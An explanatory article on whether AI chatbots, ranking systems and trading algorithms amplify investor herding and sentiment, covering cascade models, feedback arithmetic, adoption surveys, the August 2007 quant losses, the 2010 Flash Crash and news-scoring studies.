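# How machine-learning systems can amplify investor sentiment and herding, and what the evidence shows

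## Herding, sentiment and feedback: the ideas needed

Economists offer investor herding and investor sentiment as two explanations for why an asset's price departs from its fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given the income it will pay, such as a company's future dividends. Sentiment is optimism or pessimism that the facts about an asset's value do not justify. When many investors share such a mood, or herd by copying one another, their orders can push the price well above or below fundamental value. Investors who buy late in a rise lose money when the price falls back.

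Machine-learning systems are computer programs that learn patterns from data. Trading firms use them to read the news, investment apps use them to rank shares, and social networks use them to choose which posts a user sees. Investors can also ask what to buy from a language model such as ChatGPT, an AI system that learns from text and produces it. The concern is that these systems make investors trade alike or strengthen existing moods. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, lists the Bank of England, the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund among the supervisors that have flagged herding and dependence on a few AI suppliers as possible threats to financial stability. Most of the ideas needed to judge that concern predate these systems, and many date from the early 1990s.

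### Four people who buy the same share

Suppose that four people buy shares in the same airline on the same morning.

A dentist has studied an airline and thinks its shares are overpriced. Then she learns that most of her investment club has bought them, concludes that the others must know something, and buys some too. She is herding, which means setting aside her own information to follow what others do.

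Correlated trading occurs when many investors trade the same way at the same time without copying one another. It can happen for any reason, including a shared source of information. For example, thousands of people might separately ask a chatbot for a promising travel company, be given the name of the same airline, and buy its shares.

A nurse reads that an airline's profits have doubled and buys its shares because the company is now worth more. Other readers of the report do the same. Their trades are correlated, as they are in herding, but this correlation is useful because it moves the price towards fundamental value.

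An investor who buys any share that has risen by more than 10% in a month is a momentum trader. Such an investor looks only at the price, not at other investors, although their orders produced that price.

A researcher with the trading records can see the four purchases but not the motives behind them. The records show the order imbalance, which is buy volume minus sell volume as a share of the total. If small investors buy 60,000 shares and sell 40,000, their order imbalance is 20%. The records also show price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price, and whether the move lasted. A reversal is a price move that later trading undoes, and researchers usually take it as a sign that the move was not based on information. The price should stay up after the nurse's purchase but fall back after the engineer's if the chatbot had no good grounds for its answer.

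### Why ignoring one's own information can be reasonable

A perfectly rational person could make the dentist's decision. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 people who choose one after another between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out the first one's hint. It cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% chance and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whichever hint she had, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All 100 eat at A, though their hints together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own hint,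 the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that each follower does to the people behind her the herd externality.

In the same year Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often such a crowd goes wrong. An information cascade is a run of decisions in which each person follows or opposes the earlier ones whatever their own signal indicates. In the model, people in a queue adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right with probability p, and each sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals. If the first two people adopt, the third adopts even with a bad signal, because the first certainly had a good one and the second probably did. From then on nobody's choice carries any information.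 The probability that the crowd settles on the correct choice is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

If each person's signal is right 70% of the time, there is a 79% chance that a cascade has begun after two people, and the crowd ends up right about 75% of the time. Thousands of people choosing in turn are therefore right about five percentage points more often than one person alone. If they could see one another's signals, they would almost never be wrong.

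A cascade rests on so little evidence that one public announcement no more reliable than a single person's signal can break it. But public information can also reduce accuracy. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the field, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) consider a public signal that is only slightly more accurate than the private ones and is released before anyone has chosen. Everyone follows it, including the first person in the queue, so the entire crowd acts on one signal. In the example above, accuracy falls from 75% to a little over 70%. A chatbot that everyone consults before trading, and that is only a little better informed than its users, would act much like this public signal.

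It is less clear how far this applies to share markets. A share becomes more expensive as people buy it, which gives a sceptic more reason to hold back, whereas a restaurant does not raise its prices as the queue lengthens. Romano notes in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that one might therefore expect prices to remove the temptation to herd, but that theorists have since found mechanisms that can restore it. Experimenters test for herding with trading versions of the model in which the price adjusts. Cascades also require a limited set of choices, because when people can trade any amount, even a small difference in private information affects the size of the order, and later investors can learn from it. Still, the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect actions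 instead of their own signals. Pure cascades are probably rarer among investors than among diners, but herding in the looser sense is not rarer.

### Noise traders, and why informed investors do not correct the price

Herding explains why orders cluster, but not why well-informed investors don't trade against the cluster until the price is right again. One answer is noise-trader risk. Noise traders are investors whose trades carry no information about value. Suppose pessimistic noise traders have pushed a share worth $10 down to $8. An informed investor can buy at $8 and wait, but the pessimism may deepen, and if she needs her money while the price is $6, she loses even though she was right about the value. Because of this risk, she buys less than it would take to restore the price.

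The economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann introduced this idea, and Lee, Shleifer and Thaler (1991) tested it in *Investor Sentiment and the Closed-End Fund Puzzle*. A closed-end fund issues a fixed number of its own shares, which trade on an exchange, and invests the proceeds in other companies. The market value of its holdings is public, so anyone can compare the fund's share price with the value behind it, which is rarely possible for other shares. The fund's shares often sell at a discount, meaning for less than the holdings are worth. To explain the discounts, Lee and colleagues added the assumption that noise traders are more likely to own the funds than the companies the funds hold. If so, the discounts on different funds should move together, and new funds should appear when existing ones sell at a premium or a small discount. Lee and colleagues found both patterns. They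 also found that discounts narrow when the shares of small companies do well, which fits the idea that a shared mood moves both, because individual investors are the main owners of those shares too. Researchers disputed whether the discount measures sentiment, and Chopra, Lee and colleagues (1993) defended that interpretation in *Yes, Discounts on Closed-End Funds Are a Sentiment Index*.

The argument works only if noise traders are pessimistic at the same time. If their moods were independent, one trader's pessimism would offset another's optimism and the price would hardly move.

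### Why shared mistakes do not cancel

A little arithmetic makes that point exact. Let N investors each misjudge the value of a share, with a typical error (a standard deviation) of s. Let r be the correlation between any two investors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Add up the N variances of s² and the N(N − 1) covariances of rs², divide by N², and the result is

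variance of the average error = s²[(1 − r)/N + r].

As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. With a million investors and s = 1, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.001 at r = 0, so the crowd is almost exactly right despite its members' individual errors. At r = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.1, a hundred times larger. Nobody could detect a correlation of 0.01 by comparing two investors, but it makes the average error of the million as large as that of 100 independent investors, and adding another million would barely reduce it.

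Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. It can raise r while lowering s. Suppose a chatbot halves every investor's error, so that s falls from 1 to 0.5, but raises r from 0.01 to 0.1. Each investor's judgement improves, yet the standard deviation of the average error rises from 0.10 to about 0.16. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulates a market of AI-advised clients. Using published estimates of how closely AI models agree and the market shares of chatbot providers, Kohli calculates that the clients' views would behave like those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there were. This number depends heavily on the assumptions, particularly on how far the advice reflects each client's own circumstances. In the same simulations, shared views mostly moved money from one share to another, which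 caused crowding in particular shares but not market-wide selling.

### When price moves feed on themselves

Market-wide selling needs a further cause, which in Kohli's model is automatic trading rules. These can create a feedback loop, which occurs when a price move triggers trades that push the price further in the same direction. Suppose good news lifts a share by 1%, and each 1% rise triggers buying that adds a further g%. The extra g% triggers buying that adds g²%, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total rise is (1 + g + g² + g³ + ...)%, which equals 1/(1 − g)%.

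If g = 0.5, the steps are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the share ends up 2% higher. Half of that rise comes from feedback, not the news. If g = 0.9, the total rise is 10%, but the price is up only 6.5% after the first ten steps. At g = 1, every step adds another full 1%, so the price keeps climbing until something outside the loop stops it, such as buyers running out of cash, owners deciding to sell or the exchange halting trading. The same arithmetic applies to a fall. When g is close to 1, a small increase has a large effect. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total move from 10% to 20%.

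In Kohli's version, g is larger when more money follows the rule, when the rule reacts more strongly to a given price change, and when trades have a greater price impact. His formula assumes that doubling the size of an order doubles its effect on the price. Studies of real markets suggest something closer to a square-root law, in which doubling the order moves the price only about 1.4 times as far. Under that law, each wave of selling moves the price less than the one before, so cascades tend to die out instead of growing. This offers only limited protection, because trades also move prices further when markets are already volatile.

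The October 1987 crash is the standard precedent for feedback between falling prices and selling. Institutions then managed between $60 billion and $90 billion of stock under portfolio insurance, a formula that called for selling as prices fell, and a handful of them accounted for a large share of the selling in the crash. The formula was simple and involved no machine learning.

### Two measures of herding

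Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed the best-known measure of herding in 1992. For each share, they take the proportion of active investors who were buyers and compare it with the proportion of buyers across all shares in the same period. Suppose half of the fund managers who traded across the whole market were buying, but 15 of the 20 who traded one particular share bought it. The proportion of buyers in that share is 75%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. If all 20 managers had decided by tossing a coin, the average gap would still be about 9 points, and subtracting this leaves a herding measure of about 16 points. Researchers then average the measure over many shares and periods, because a single share is weak evidence.

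The return-dispersion test, introduced by William Christie and Roger Huang in 1995, uses only prices. Companies differ in how strongly they respond to the market, so a big market move should spread their returns out. Suppose three shares normally move half as much as the market, exactly as much, and one and a half times as much. On a day when the market rises 2%, they gain 1%, 2% and 3%, and their average distance from the market's return is about 0.7 percentage points. On a 6% day they should gain 3%, 6% and 9%, an average distance of 2 points. If they gain 5%, 6% and 7% instead, the distance is still about 0.7 points, and a researcher would suspect that investors had stopped distinguishing between companies and were buying the whole market together.

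Neither measure separates imitation from a shared response to news. The 15 managers may have copied each other, or all 15 may have read the profit report that persuaded the nurse. The three shares may have moved together because of a herd, or because a surprise cut in interest rates was good for all three. Both measures record trades or prices, but the dentist and the nurse differ in why they bought. An automated system adds the engineer as another possibility, and he looks the same as both of them in this data, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish the three.

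### Why researchers look for accidents

Comparing people who use a system with people who don't is difficult because the two groups differ to begin with. In June 2026, the polling company YouGov found that 54% of self-directed US investors who get investment information from AI were very or extremely confident in managing their money, against 35% of all self-directed investors. AI may have made them confident, or confident people may be more likely to try AI, in which case they might have traded differently from non-users even without it. YouGov's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

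Outages help separate a system's effect from that of common news because they cut off all its users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to any company's prospects, while news continues to arrive. If trades become less alike during the outage and more alike when the system returns, the system is a much better explanation than common news. Software errors that briefly show an app's users the wrong information can serve the same purpose, since investors who respond to an error cannot be responding to facts. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) applies the outage approach to herding among individual investors.

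Studying outages captures investors' quick reactions but misses any effect that years of use have on their habits, because an outage lasts only hours and investors can put off a question until the evening. Heavy traffic also causes some outages, and market turmoil may be the reason for the traffic. Studies need to check for this, for instance by comparing shares that are popular with the system's users to similar shares that are not.

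### Routes from a system to a price

There are at least five ways in which an automated system could amplify sentiment, and they work on different parts of the arithmetic.

Speed matters because programs that trade within seconds of a headline can move a price before slower investors, who might disagree, have placed an order. Ranking concentrates attention on a few shares, which raises r even among people who never communicate with each other. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes experiments in which people could see what earlier visitors to an online music shop had downloaded. Separate copies of the shop produced very different popularity charts, so a song's rank depended heavily on who happened to come first. Filtering, the selection of posts that a user is likely to enjoy, can create an echo chamber, where investors mostly see views that match their own and moods last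 longer or grow more extreme.

Shared advice raises r directly, as with the engineer. According to an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, Professor Wu, who studies the questions investors put to chatbots, thinks that generative AI collects and repeats the sentiment already in the market, and that users who trust the answers and act on them together could push a price up. Automatic selling raises g, because rules that cut holdings when prices fall or become volatile make one decline cause the next.

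Machine-learning systems could also reduce sentiment and herding. A chatbot that corrects mistakes lowers s, for example. He cites early evidence that generative AI makes individual investors' trades more informative, but calls the net effect unclear.

### How many investors use AI

The effect of shared advice on prices also depends on how many people take it. Estimates from 2026 surveys range from 14% to about 80%, and much of the spread comes from who ran each survey and whom it sampled.

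Several of the high figures come from companies with something to sell. SoFi's *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) comes from a US financial firm that offers investing services. Investing.com's *Nearly two-thirds of retail investors now use AI to inform investment decisions* (2026) covers people drawn from the website's own users, and the company sells AI investing tools. InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* (2026) reports a survey by BridgeWise, an AI vendor. InvestmentNews' *Half of investors now turning to AI for financial decisions* (2026) reports a global consumer poll by the consulting firm EY. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports figures from the fund manager Fidelity International. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, has no product to sell, but its *Young investors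 trust AI more than TV or celebrities* covers only people aged 18 to 40.

| Who ran the survey | Whom they asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 666 UK adults aged 18–40 who own investments or would consider them | Has used AI for help with investing | Four in five |
| BridgeWise, in InvestmentNews | 2,100 people in 19 countries | Uses AI tools to support investment decisions | 78% |
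| SoFi | 1,000 US adults | Turns to AI with investing questions | 75% of investors |
| Investing.com | 938 of its own US users | Has used AI to assist with investment decisions | 62% |
| EY, in InvestmentNews | Consumers worldwide | Has used AI for savings or investment decisions | 49% |
| Fidelity International, in International Adviser | UK investors, within a survey of 13,000 | Uses generative AI to support investment decisions | 23% |
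| YouGov | 854 US investors without a current adviser | Uses AI to learn about investment products or strategies | 14% |

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. "Has used" includes people who tried a chatbot once, and 11% of Investing.com's respondents had experimented only once or twice. YouGov asked about present use and weighted its answers to match the US population, so its 14% is probably the closest to regular use among ordinary investors, though it leaves out people who have an adviser. Commercial interest cannot explain the whole gap, because *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024), an academic survey of 2,175 individual investors, found that nearly half already used generative AI. Use is rising in any case. *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025), a survey of 11,000 investors in 13 countries by the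 trading platform eToro, found that the share using AI to pick or alter investments rose from 13% to 19% in a year.

Investors who use AI do not necessarily follow its advice. Among SoFi's respondents, 86% of those who used AI for investing had made a decision based on its output, but 74% of investors said they always or often checked AI information against other sources first. In the FCA's younger sample, 38% thought it fine to decide on AI output alone. The effect on prices also depends on how much money follows AI advice. YouGov found AI use among 25% of Generation Z investors and only 4% of Baby Boomers, who have had decades longer to build up savings, so the share of invested money that follows AI advice is probably smaller than the share of investors who ask for it.

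## When trading algorithms act alike: August 2007, the 2010 Flash Crash and currency markets

Computer programs were trading in large volumes long before investors could ask chatbots for advice, and they provide early evidence of what happens when many automated systems place similar orders at once. In August 2007 and on 6 May 2010, prices in US markets moved sharply and then largely recovered. Most of the programs involved followed fixed rules written by people, and neither episode began with investor sentiment. Both are evidence about correlated trading and feedback loops, which can move prices whether the orders come from a machine-learning model or a simple formula.

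### August 2007: many funds with the same positions

Quantitative funds use mathematical models to choose investments. The funds that lost most in August 2007 were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold others short in equal amounts. To sell a share short is to borrow it, sell it and buy it back later, which makes money if the price falls. When the whole market drops, a market-neutral fund loses on the shares it owns but gains about as much on those it shorted, so it should be safe from most market swings.

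Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, cite press reports that a fund at Highbridge Capital Management was down 18% for the month by 8 August 2007, and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Hedge funds rarely disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type as the funds'. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, in proportion to their distance from the average. If three shares returned −2%, 0% and +5%, the average is 1%, so the strategy buys the first two in the ratio 3 to 1 and shorts the third by the same total amount. It makes money when the previous day's moves partly reverse.

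The strategy had become much less profitable as investors put more money into trading the same reversals. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more, which increased their leverage. Khandani and Lo calculated that in 2006 a fund needed leverage of almost 8:1 to match the strategy's 1998 return, meaning its purchases and short sales together were about eight times its own capital. They then calculated what the strategy would have earned in the week of the losses at the standard 2:1 and at 8:1.

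| Date in August 2007 | Simulated return at 2:1 | Simulated return at 8:1 | S&P 500 index of large US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost a quarter of its capital in three days. The wider market rose on the first two of those days, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the losses.

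Khandani and Lo suggest the cause was one or more large market-neutral funds quickly closing their positions. Selling the shares a fund owns pushes their prices down, and buying back the shares it has shorted pushes their prices up, so any other fund with similar positions loses on both sides. The index barely moves because the purchases roughly match the sales.

Leverage turned those losses into more selling. Take a fund with $25 million of capital that owns $100 million of shares and has shorted another $100 million. On Wednesday's figures, it loses about $2.8 million. That leaves $22.2 million of capital behind $200 million of positions, so its leverage rises from 8:1 to 9:1. To get back to 8:1, it must close about $23 million of positions, eight times what it lost. Those trades move prices against the next fund, which then has to do the same. This is the feedback loop described earlier,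 and borrowing is the main reason g is high.

Most of the move reversed on Friday, apparently because the selling had ended or new buyers had noticed the distorted prices. Funds that had cut their positions to limit losses gained least from the recovery. An investment of $100 in the 8:1 strategy on Monday night was worth about $75 by Thursday night. Friday's rebound raised that to about $93 if the strategy kept its positions, but only to about $84 if it had halved them beforehand.

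The funds could end up with the same positions without copying one another. Khandani and Lo point out that managers tested their models on the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well, and that many used the same commercial software to measure risk. This is correlated trading from shared sources, and the evidence does not show herding. They also imagine popular funds buying every share with an odd identification number and shorting every share with an even one. The strategy makes no economic sense, but if enough money followed it, a large fund that closed its positions in a hurry would inflict losses on the rest. The danger came from the overlap between funds and from their borrowing, so better models would not have removed it.

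### How much of the 2007 account is inference

Share prices, index returns and the reported fund losses are on record, but nobody has publicly documented which fund sold first. Khandani and Lo had no trading records from hedge funds or their brokers, so they inferred the sale from its effects.

The reversal is Khandani and Lo's best evidence. If the models had stopped working, or if news had changed what the shares were worth, prices should have stayed at their new levels. The losses were also worst among medium-sized companies. Khandani and Lo sorted companies into ten groups by size. At 2:1 leverage, the strategy lost between 8.1% and 9.3% over the three days in four of the middle groups, compared with 6.9% across all shares. Large funds would have concentrated on medium-sized companies, because the biggest ones offered little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in volume.

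Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, came close to collapse in autumn 1998 after losses in bond markets, yet Khandani and Lo found little or no effect on the same simulated share strategy. By 2007, far more money was following such strategies, with more borrowing behind it. Fewer firms in 1998 were running both bond and share strategies, so trouble in one market was less likely to force sales in the other. All three differences fit the idea that overlap and leverage made the system fragile, although comparing two episodes cannot show how much each one contributed.

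Explanations of why the first seller sold are guesses. Losses on US mortgages may have led a bank or a fund with several strategies to raise cash by selling what was easiest to sell. Khandani and Lo consider it equally possible that several managers independently chose to reduce their borrowing, without realising how many others held the same shares.

The starting date is uncertain too. In *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, a follow-up study using about 805 million individual share trades, Khandani and Lo found that portfolios built on common measures of cheapness had been losing money since July. They identified a burst of selling on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. and another on 6 August from the market's open until 1 p.m. The daily figures in the table show a gain for 6 August and do not reveal the second burst. They also found signs that market makers, the traders who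 stand ready to buy and sell throughout the day, committed less money from 8 August. If so, the losses grew partly because the usual buyers pulled back. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative".

### 6 May 2010: one large order and too few buyers

The Flash Crash is much better documented. It began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 and were then worth a little over $50,000 each. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings in September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its shares against a fall in the market. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about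 $4.1 billion.

The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 9,000 in the next. Such a rule is meant to hide a large order in a busy market, but volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. When short-term traders resell contracts to one another, volume rises even though nobody has bought them to hold, and the program sells faster.

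Buyers were already scarce. According to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, waiting buy orders could absorb about 100,000 contracts in the morning, under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The futures price fell 5% in about five minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the futures were almost back to their earlier level.

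### What high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this with the CFTC's confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that traded actively but ended each day with almost no position, they labelled the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders. They based the labels on trading in the three days before the crash, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect them.

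Those 16 accounts did not start the crash and could not have stopped it. They handled about a third of the volume on the earlier days but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. A larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500, while the order was for 75,000. In the minutes before the crash, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than were bought by investors who meant to keep them. Traders who could sell shares or index funds at the same time probably bought most of the difference, and in doing so spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market.

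Kirilenko and colleagues also compared second-by-second changes in the high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in the price. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the days before, whereas it changed for the slower intermediaries. On ordinary days the high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell, and the same habit adds to the pressure when a large order is already pushing the price down. Shortly before the five-second halt, the price fell further as they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause, because prices and holdings affect each other.

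Berman described something similar in the share market, where 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers, roughly in line with everyone else. He said they had not directly caused the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down as prices declined".

The strangest prices came after the futures market had begun to recover. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, some at a penny or less. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, was down 36% at its lowest point, then rose more than 25% in the next five minutes. Many of the firms that normally supply buy and sell orders told SEC staff that they had cut back or stopped. Prices had moved beyond the limits in their systems, and some could not tell whether the moves were real or a data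 fault. Each firm had a sensible reason to pause, but so many paused at about the same time that hardly any buyers remained. Programs can therefore damage a market by withdrawing together as well as by selling together. Market makers may also have withdrawn together in August 2007.

Researchers still dispute how much the large order mattered. The company sold about 35,000 contracts before 2:45 and the rest while prices were recovering, so the speed of the selling and the shortage of buyers at that moment must have mattered as well as the order's size. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, who found signs of abnormal and one-sided trading hours earlier, and another by Menkveld and Yueshen, who argue that the normal link between the futures and the matching index fund may have broken down. Both accounts are consistent with the order triggering the crash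 in a market that was already fragile.

Regulators responded by introducing trading pauses for individual shares, at first whenever a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. A pause gives people time to check whether a price makes sense, which is probably why a five-second pause was enough in the futures market.

### Currency markets: alike on most days, and mostly useful

Studies of crashes cannot show how often programs trade alike without doing harm, because they look only at cases where something went wrong. The best evidence on that question comes from the currency market. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2009) uses records from an electronic platform on which banks and other dealers trade with one another. The records cover most such trading in three currency pairs (euro-dollar, dollar-yen and euro-yen). They give the size and direction of computers' and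 humans' trades for every minute of 2006 and 2007, and Chaboud and colleagues later extended the period back to 2003.

Each trade in the data has a human or a computer on each side, which makes it possible to test whether computers act alike. Suppose that computers place 40% of the orders that wait on the platform and 40% of the orders that trade against them. If orders were matched at random, computers would be on both sides of 16% of trades. If most computers want to buy at the same moment, fewer of them can trade with one another, and the share will be lower. Chaboud and colleagues found that the computers' trades tended to be correlated, and concluded that their strategies were less varied than those of humans.

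Chaboud and colleagues did not find that this made exchange rates more volatile. A simple comparison of busy and quiet days could not have settled the matter, because turbulent days may attract computer trading or drive it away. They instead used the capacity for computer trading already installed on the platform. Greater capacity leads to more computer trading, but dealers need time to connect new systems, so a day's turmoil cannot change that day's capacity. The part of computer trading that capacity predicts should therefore be free of the day's turmoil. That part was associated, if anything, with slightly lower volatility. The method works only if nothing else that affects volatility was changing in step with capacity, which is hard to guarantee over two years.

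The result was harmless partly because many of the programs were doing triangular arbitrage, which exploits mismatched exchange rates. Suppose a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 110 yen, so a euro should cost 154 yen. If someone offers 154.20 yen for a euro, a program can buy euros with dollars, sell them for yen, change the yen back into dollars and keep the difference. Several programs will detect the same gap and place the same orders, so their trades are highly correlated, and those orders close the gap. In a 2013 version of their paper, Chaboud and colleagues found that computer trading made such gaps rarer and also made it harder to predict the next small price move from the last one.

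In the 2012 version, trades started by humans accounted for a larger share of the variation in exchange rates than trades started by computers, which suggests that information about value was still coming mainly from people. Chaboud and colleagues wrote in the 2014 version that the correlation between programs does not appear to make the market work worse, "at least not on average", but an average over several years includes very few moments like 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010. The dealers were also trading some of the most actively traded assets in the world, where a given order moves the price far less than it would in the shares of a medium-sized company.

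The three cases are therefore compatible. Similar programs can improve prices for years if their orders are small compared with what others can absorb and losses do not force them to trade. In August 2007, the funds' orders were large compared with what others could absorb, and losses forced them to trade.

### Funds that use AI, and what supervisors warn of

Almost none of this evidence concerns machine learning. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 offers some evidence on AI-driven trading, using data on exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange). Actively managed US share ETFs typically replaced their holdings less than once a year, whereas AI-driven ETFs did so about once a month. Some of the AI-driven funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF saw as a risk that such funds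 would sell together under stress.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Few AI-driven funds existed in 2020, and they held a tiny part of the market. High turnover shows that a fund trades often, but not that it trades in the same direction as other funds. Nearly everyone traded more in March 2020, including people who used no computer model. To show that AI-driven funds act alike, a researcher would have to apply something like Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny's herding measure. Simulations give larger effects, but the results depend on their assumptions. Kohli's simulation of the 2020 crash, with AI agents managing 10% of the market, produces a fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper.

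The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading more correlated and amplify stress. It also warned that many firms depend on a few AI suppliers, but acknowledged that authorities had little data on how firms use AI. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring firms' use of AI, and listed the lack of comparable data among the main obstacles.

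In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. This scenario closely resembles August 2007. The committee presented it as a possible result of firms adopting the technology, not as something it had observed. It also expected benefits, since AI may help prices reflect new information sooner.

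## Algorithms that read the news

The programs involved in August 2007 and the Flash Crash responded to prices and trading volumes. Others trade on the news itself, within a second of publication. A program that interprets an article correctly moves the price to its new level sooner, but one that misinterprets it can push the price the wrong way before people have read the headline.

### From article to score

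Trading firms can buy news-analytics services that turn each article into numbers. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters both sold such services by 2013. According to Fortune (2013), their software tagged individual words with sentiment values and added up the values, so words like "bombing" and "injured" would produce a very negative total.

RavenPack, another provider, scores every article on the Dow Jones Newswire. Its software identifies the companies in an article and gives each one a relevance score from 0 to 100, which measures how much the article matters to that company. A company that announces a share buyback gets 100, while a bank that advises on a takeover gets about 20. A sentiment score, also from 0 to 100, rates the news as good or bad, with 50 as neutral. Subscribers, many of them hedge funds, receive the scores about 0.3 seconds after the article appears.

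RavenPack advises users to ignore articles with a relevance score below 90. *News-based trading strategies* (2018) describes how trading programs combine relevance and sentiment scores with live market data to trigger orders. A simple program might buy whenever relevance is at least 90, sentiment is above 60 and the price has not yet risen.

### Separating the score from the news

When a company reports higher profits, the article about it gets a positive score and its shares rise. The shares would have risen on the profits alone, so the rise doesn't show that the score had any effect. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, used RavenPack's mistakes to get around this problem.

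RavenPack began sending these fast scores to traders in April 2009 and released a much improved version of its software in September 2012. It also ran each version on articles going back to February 2004. Von Beschwitz and colleagues could therefore compare the score traders received for an article at the time with the score from the later software, which they assumed was more accurate.

Some of the old scores were false alarms, in which the old software rated an article as relevant to a company and the new software did not. On 23 May 2012, for example, SPS Commerce announced that the software company NetSuite had named it partner of the year. The award meant little for NetSuite's profits, but the old software gave the article a relevance score of 96 for NetSuite, compared with 20 from the new software. NetSuite's share price rose immediately and partly fell back after 30 seconds.

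Other articles were misses, which the old software rated as unimportant or failed to link to the company. In news from April 2009 to September 2012 on about 4,000 US companies, von Beschwitz and colleagues counted 7,342 misses and 314,570 articles that both versions rated as important. Comparing these groups gives the cleaner test, because their news was of similar importance but traders received a high relevance score only for the second group.

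Von Beschwitz and colleagues measured how much of the two-minute price response to an article came in the first five seconds, too soon for a person to read the article and trade on it. If a stock moves 2 cents in the first five seconds and another 8 cents over the rest of the two minutes, that figure is 20%. They then repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2009, before anyone had received the scores. If the correctly rated articles were simply more newsworthy, prices should have responded to them faster in those years as well.

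| Difference between correctly rated articles and misses | While traders received the scores | Before the scores existed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the price response in the first five seconds (average 13.2%) | +1.3 percentage points | −0.01 points |
| Share of two-minute trading volume in the first five seconds (average 5.8%) | +0.5 points | +0.02 points |
| Five-second price move in the direction of the sentiment score | +0.45 basis points | +0.11 basis points |
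| Index of the cost of immediate trading | +0.013 | +0.004 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percent. All four differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. This is strong evidence that the scores themselves changed how people and programs traded.

The bottom row shows that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, fell after correctly rated articles. The index compares the cost of trading immediately with its level a few minutes earlier. A rise of 0.013 corresponds to a cost about 5% higher, assuming it would otherwise have stayed the same. Von Beschwitz and colleagues attribute this to unequal information. Dealers without the scores cannot tell whether the next buyer already knows about a takeover, so they charge everyone more for a few seconds.

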